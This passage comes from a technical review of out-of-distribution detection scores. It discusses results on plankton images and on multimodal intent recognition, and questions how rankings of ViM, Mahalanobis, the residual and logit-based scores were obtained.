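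Han and colleagues compared 22 scores on plankton images, including the residual, Mahalanobis and KNN, and found ViM clearly the best, especially on far-OOD images, where it is also strong in OpenOOD. However, they trained nine architectures and reported each score on the one where it did best. This favours scores whose results vary widely between networks, so the ranking doesn't show which score to use with a particular classifier.

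The advantage of features over logits also appears outside image classification. *Multimodal Classification and Out-of-distribution Detection for Multimodal Intent Understanding* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to recognise a speaker's intention, such as comforting or taunting, from text, video and audio. Of the six scores compared, Mahalanobis had the best AUROC on two datasets and came just behind the residual on the third. Energy, maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability were the three worst scores on every dataset.

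The network was trained with artificial OOD examples made by mixing the features of different intentions, so the ranking may not apply to an ordinary classifier. On one of the two datasets where Mahalanobis ranked first, the OOD examples also have distinctive features, such as missing text, that make them easier to detect.

The residual's weaker results may be due to the small value of $D$, the dimension of the principal subspace. $D$ equals the number of classes, which is 20 on one dataset and 11 on the others, so most of the 768 feature directions enter the residual. These include any directions that normally vary a lot within a class, which Mahalanobis would scale down. The paper instead attributes the weaker results to the residual using only the principal subspace, but the residual measures what lies outside that subspace.
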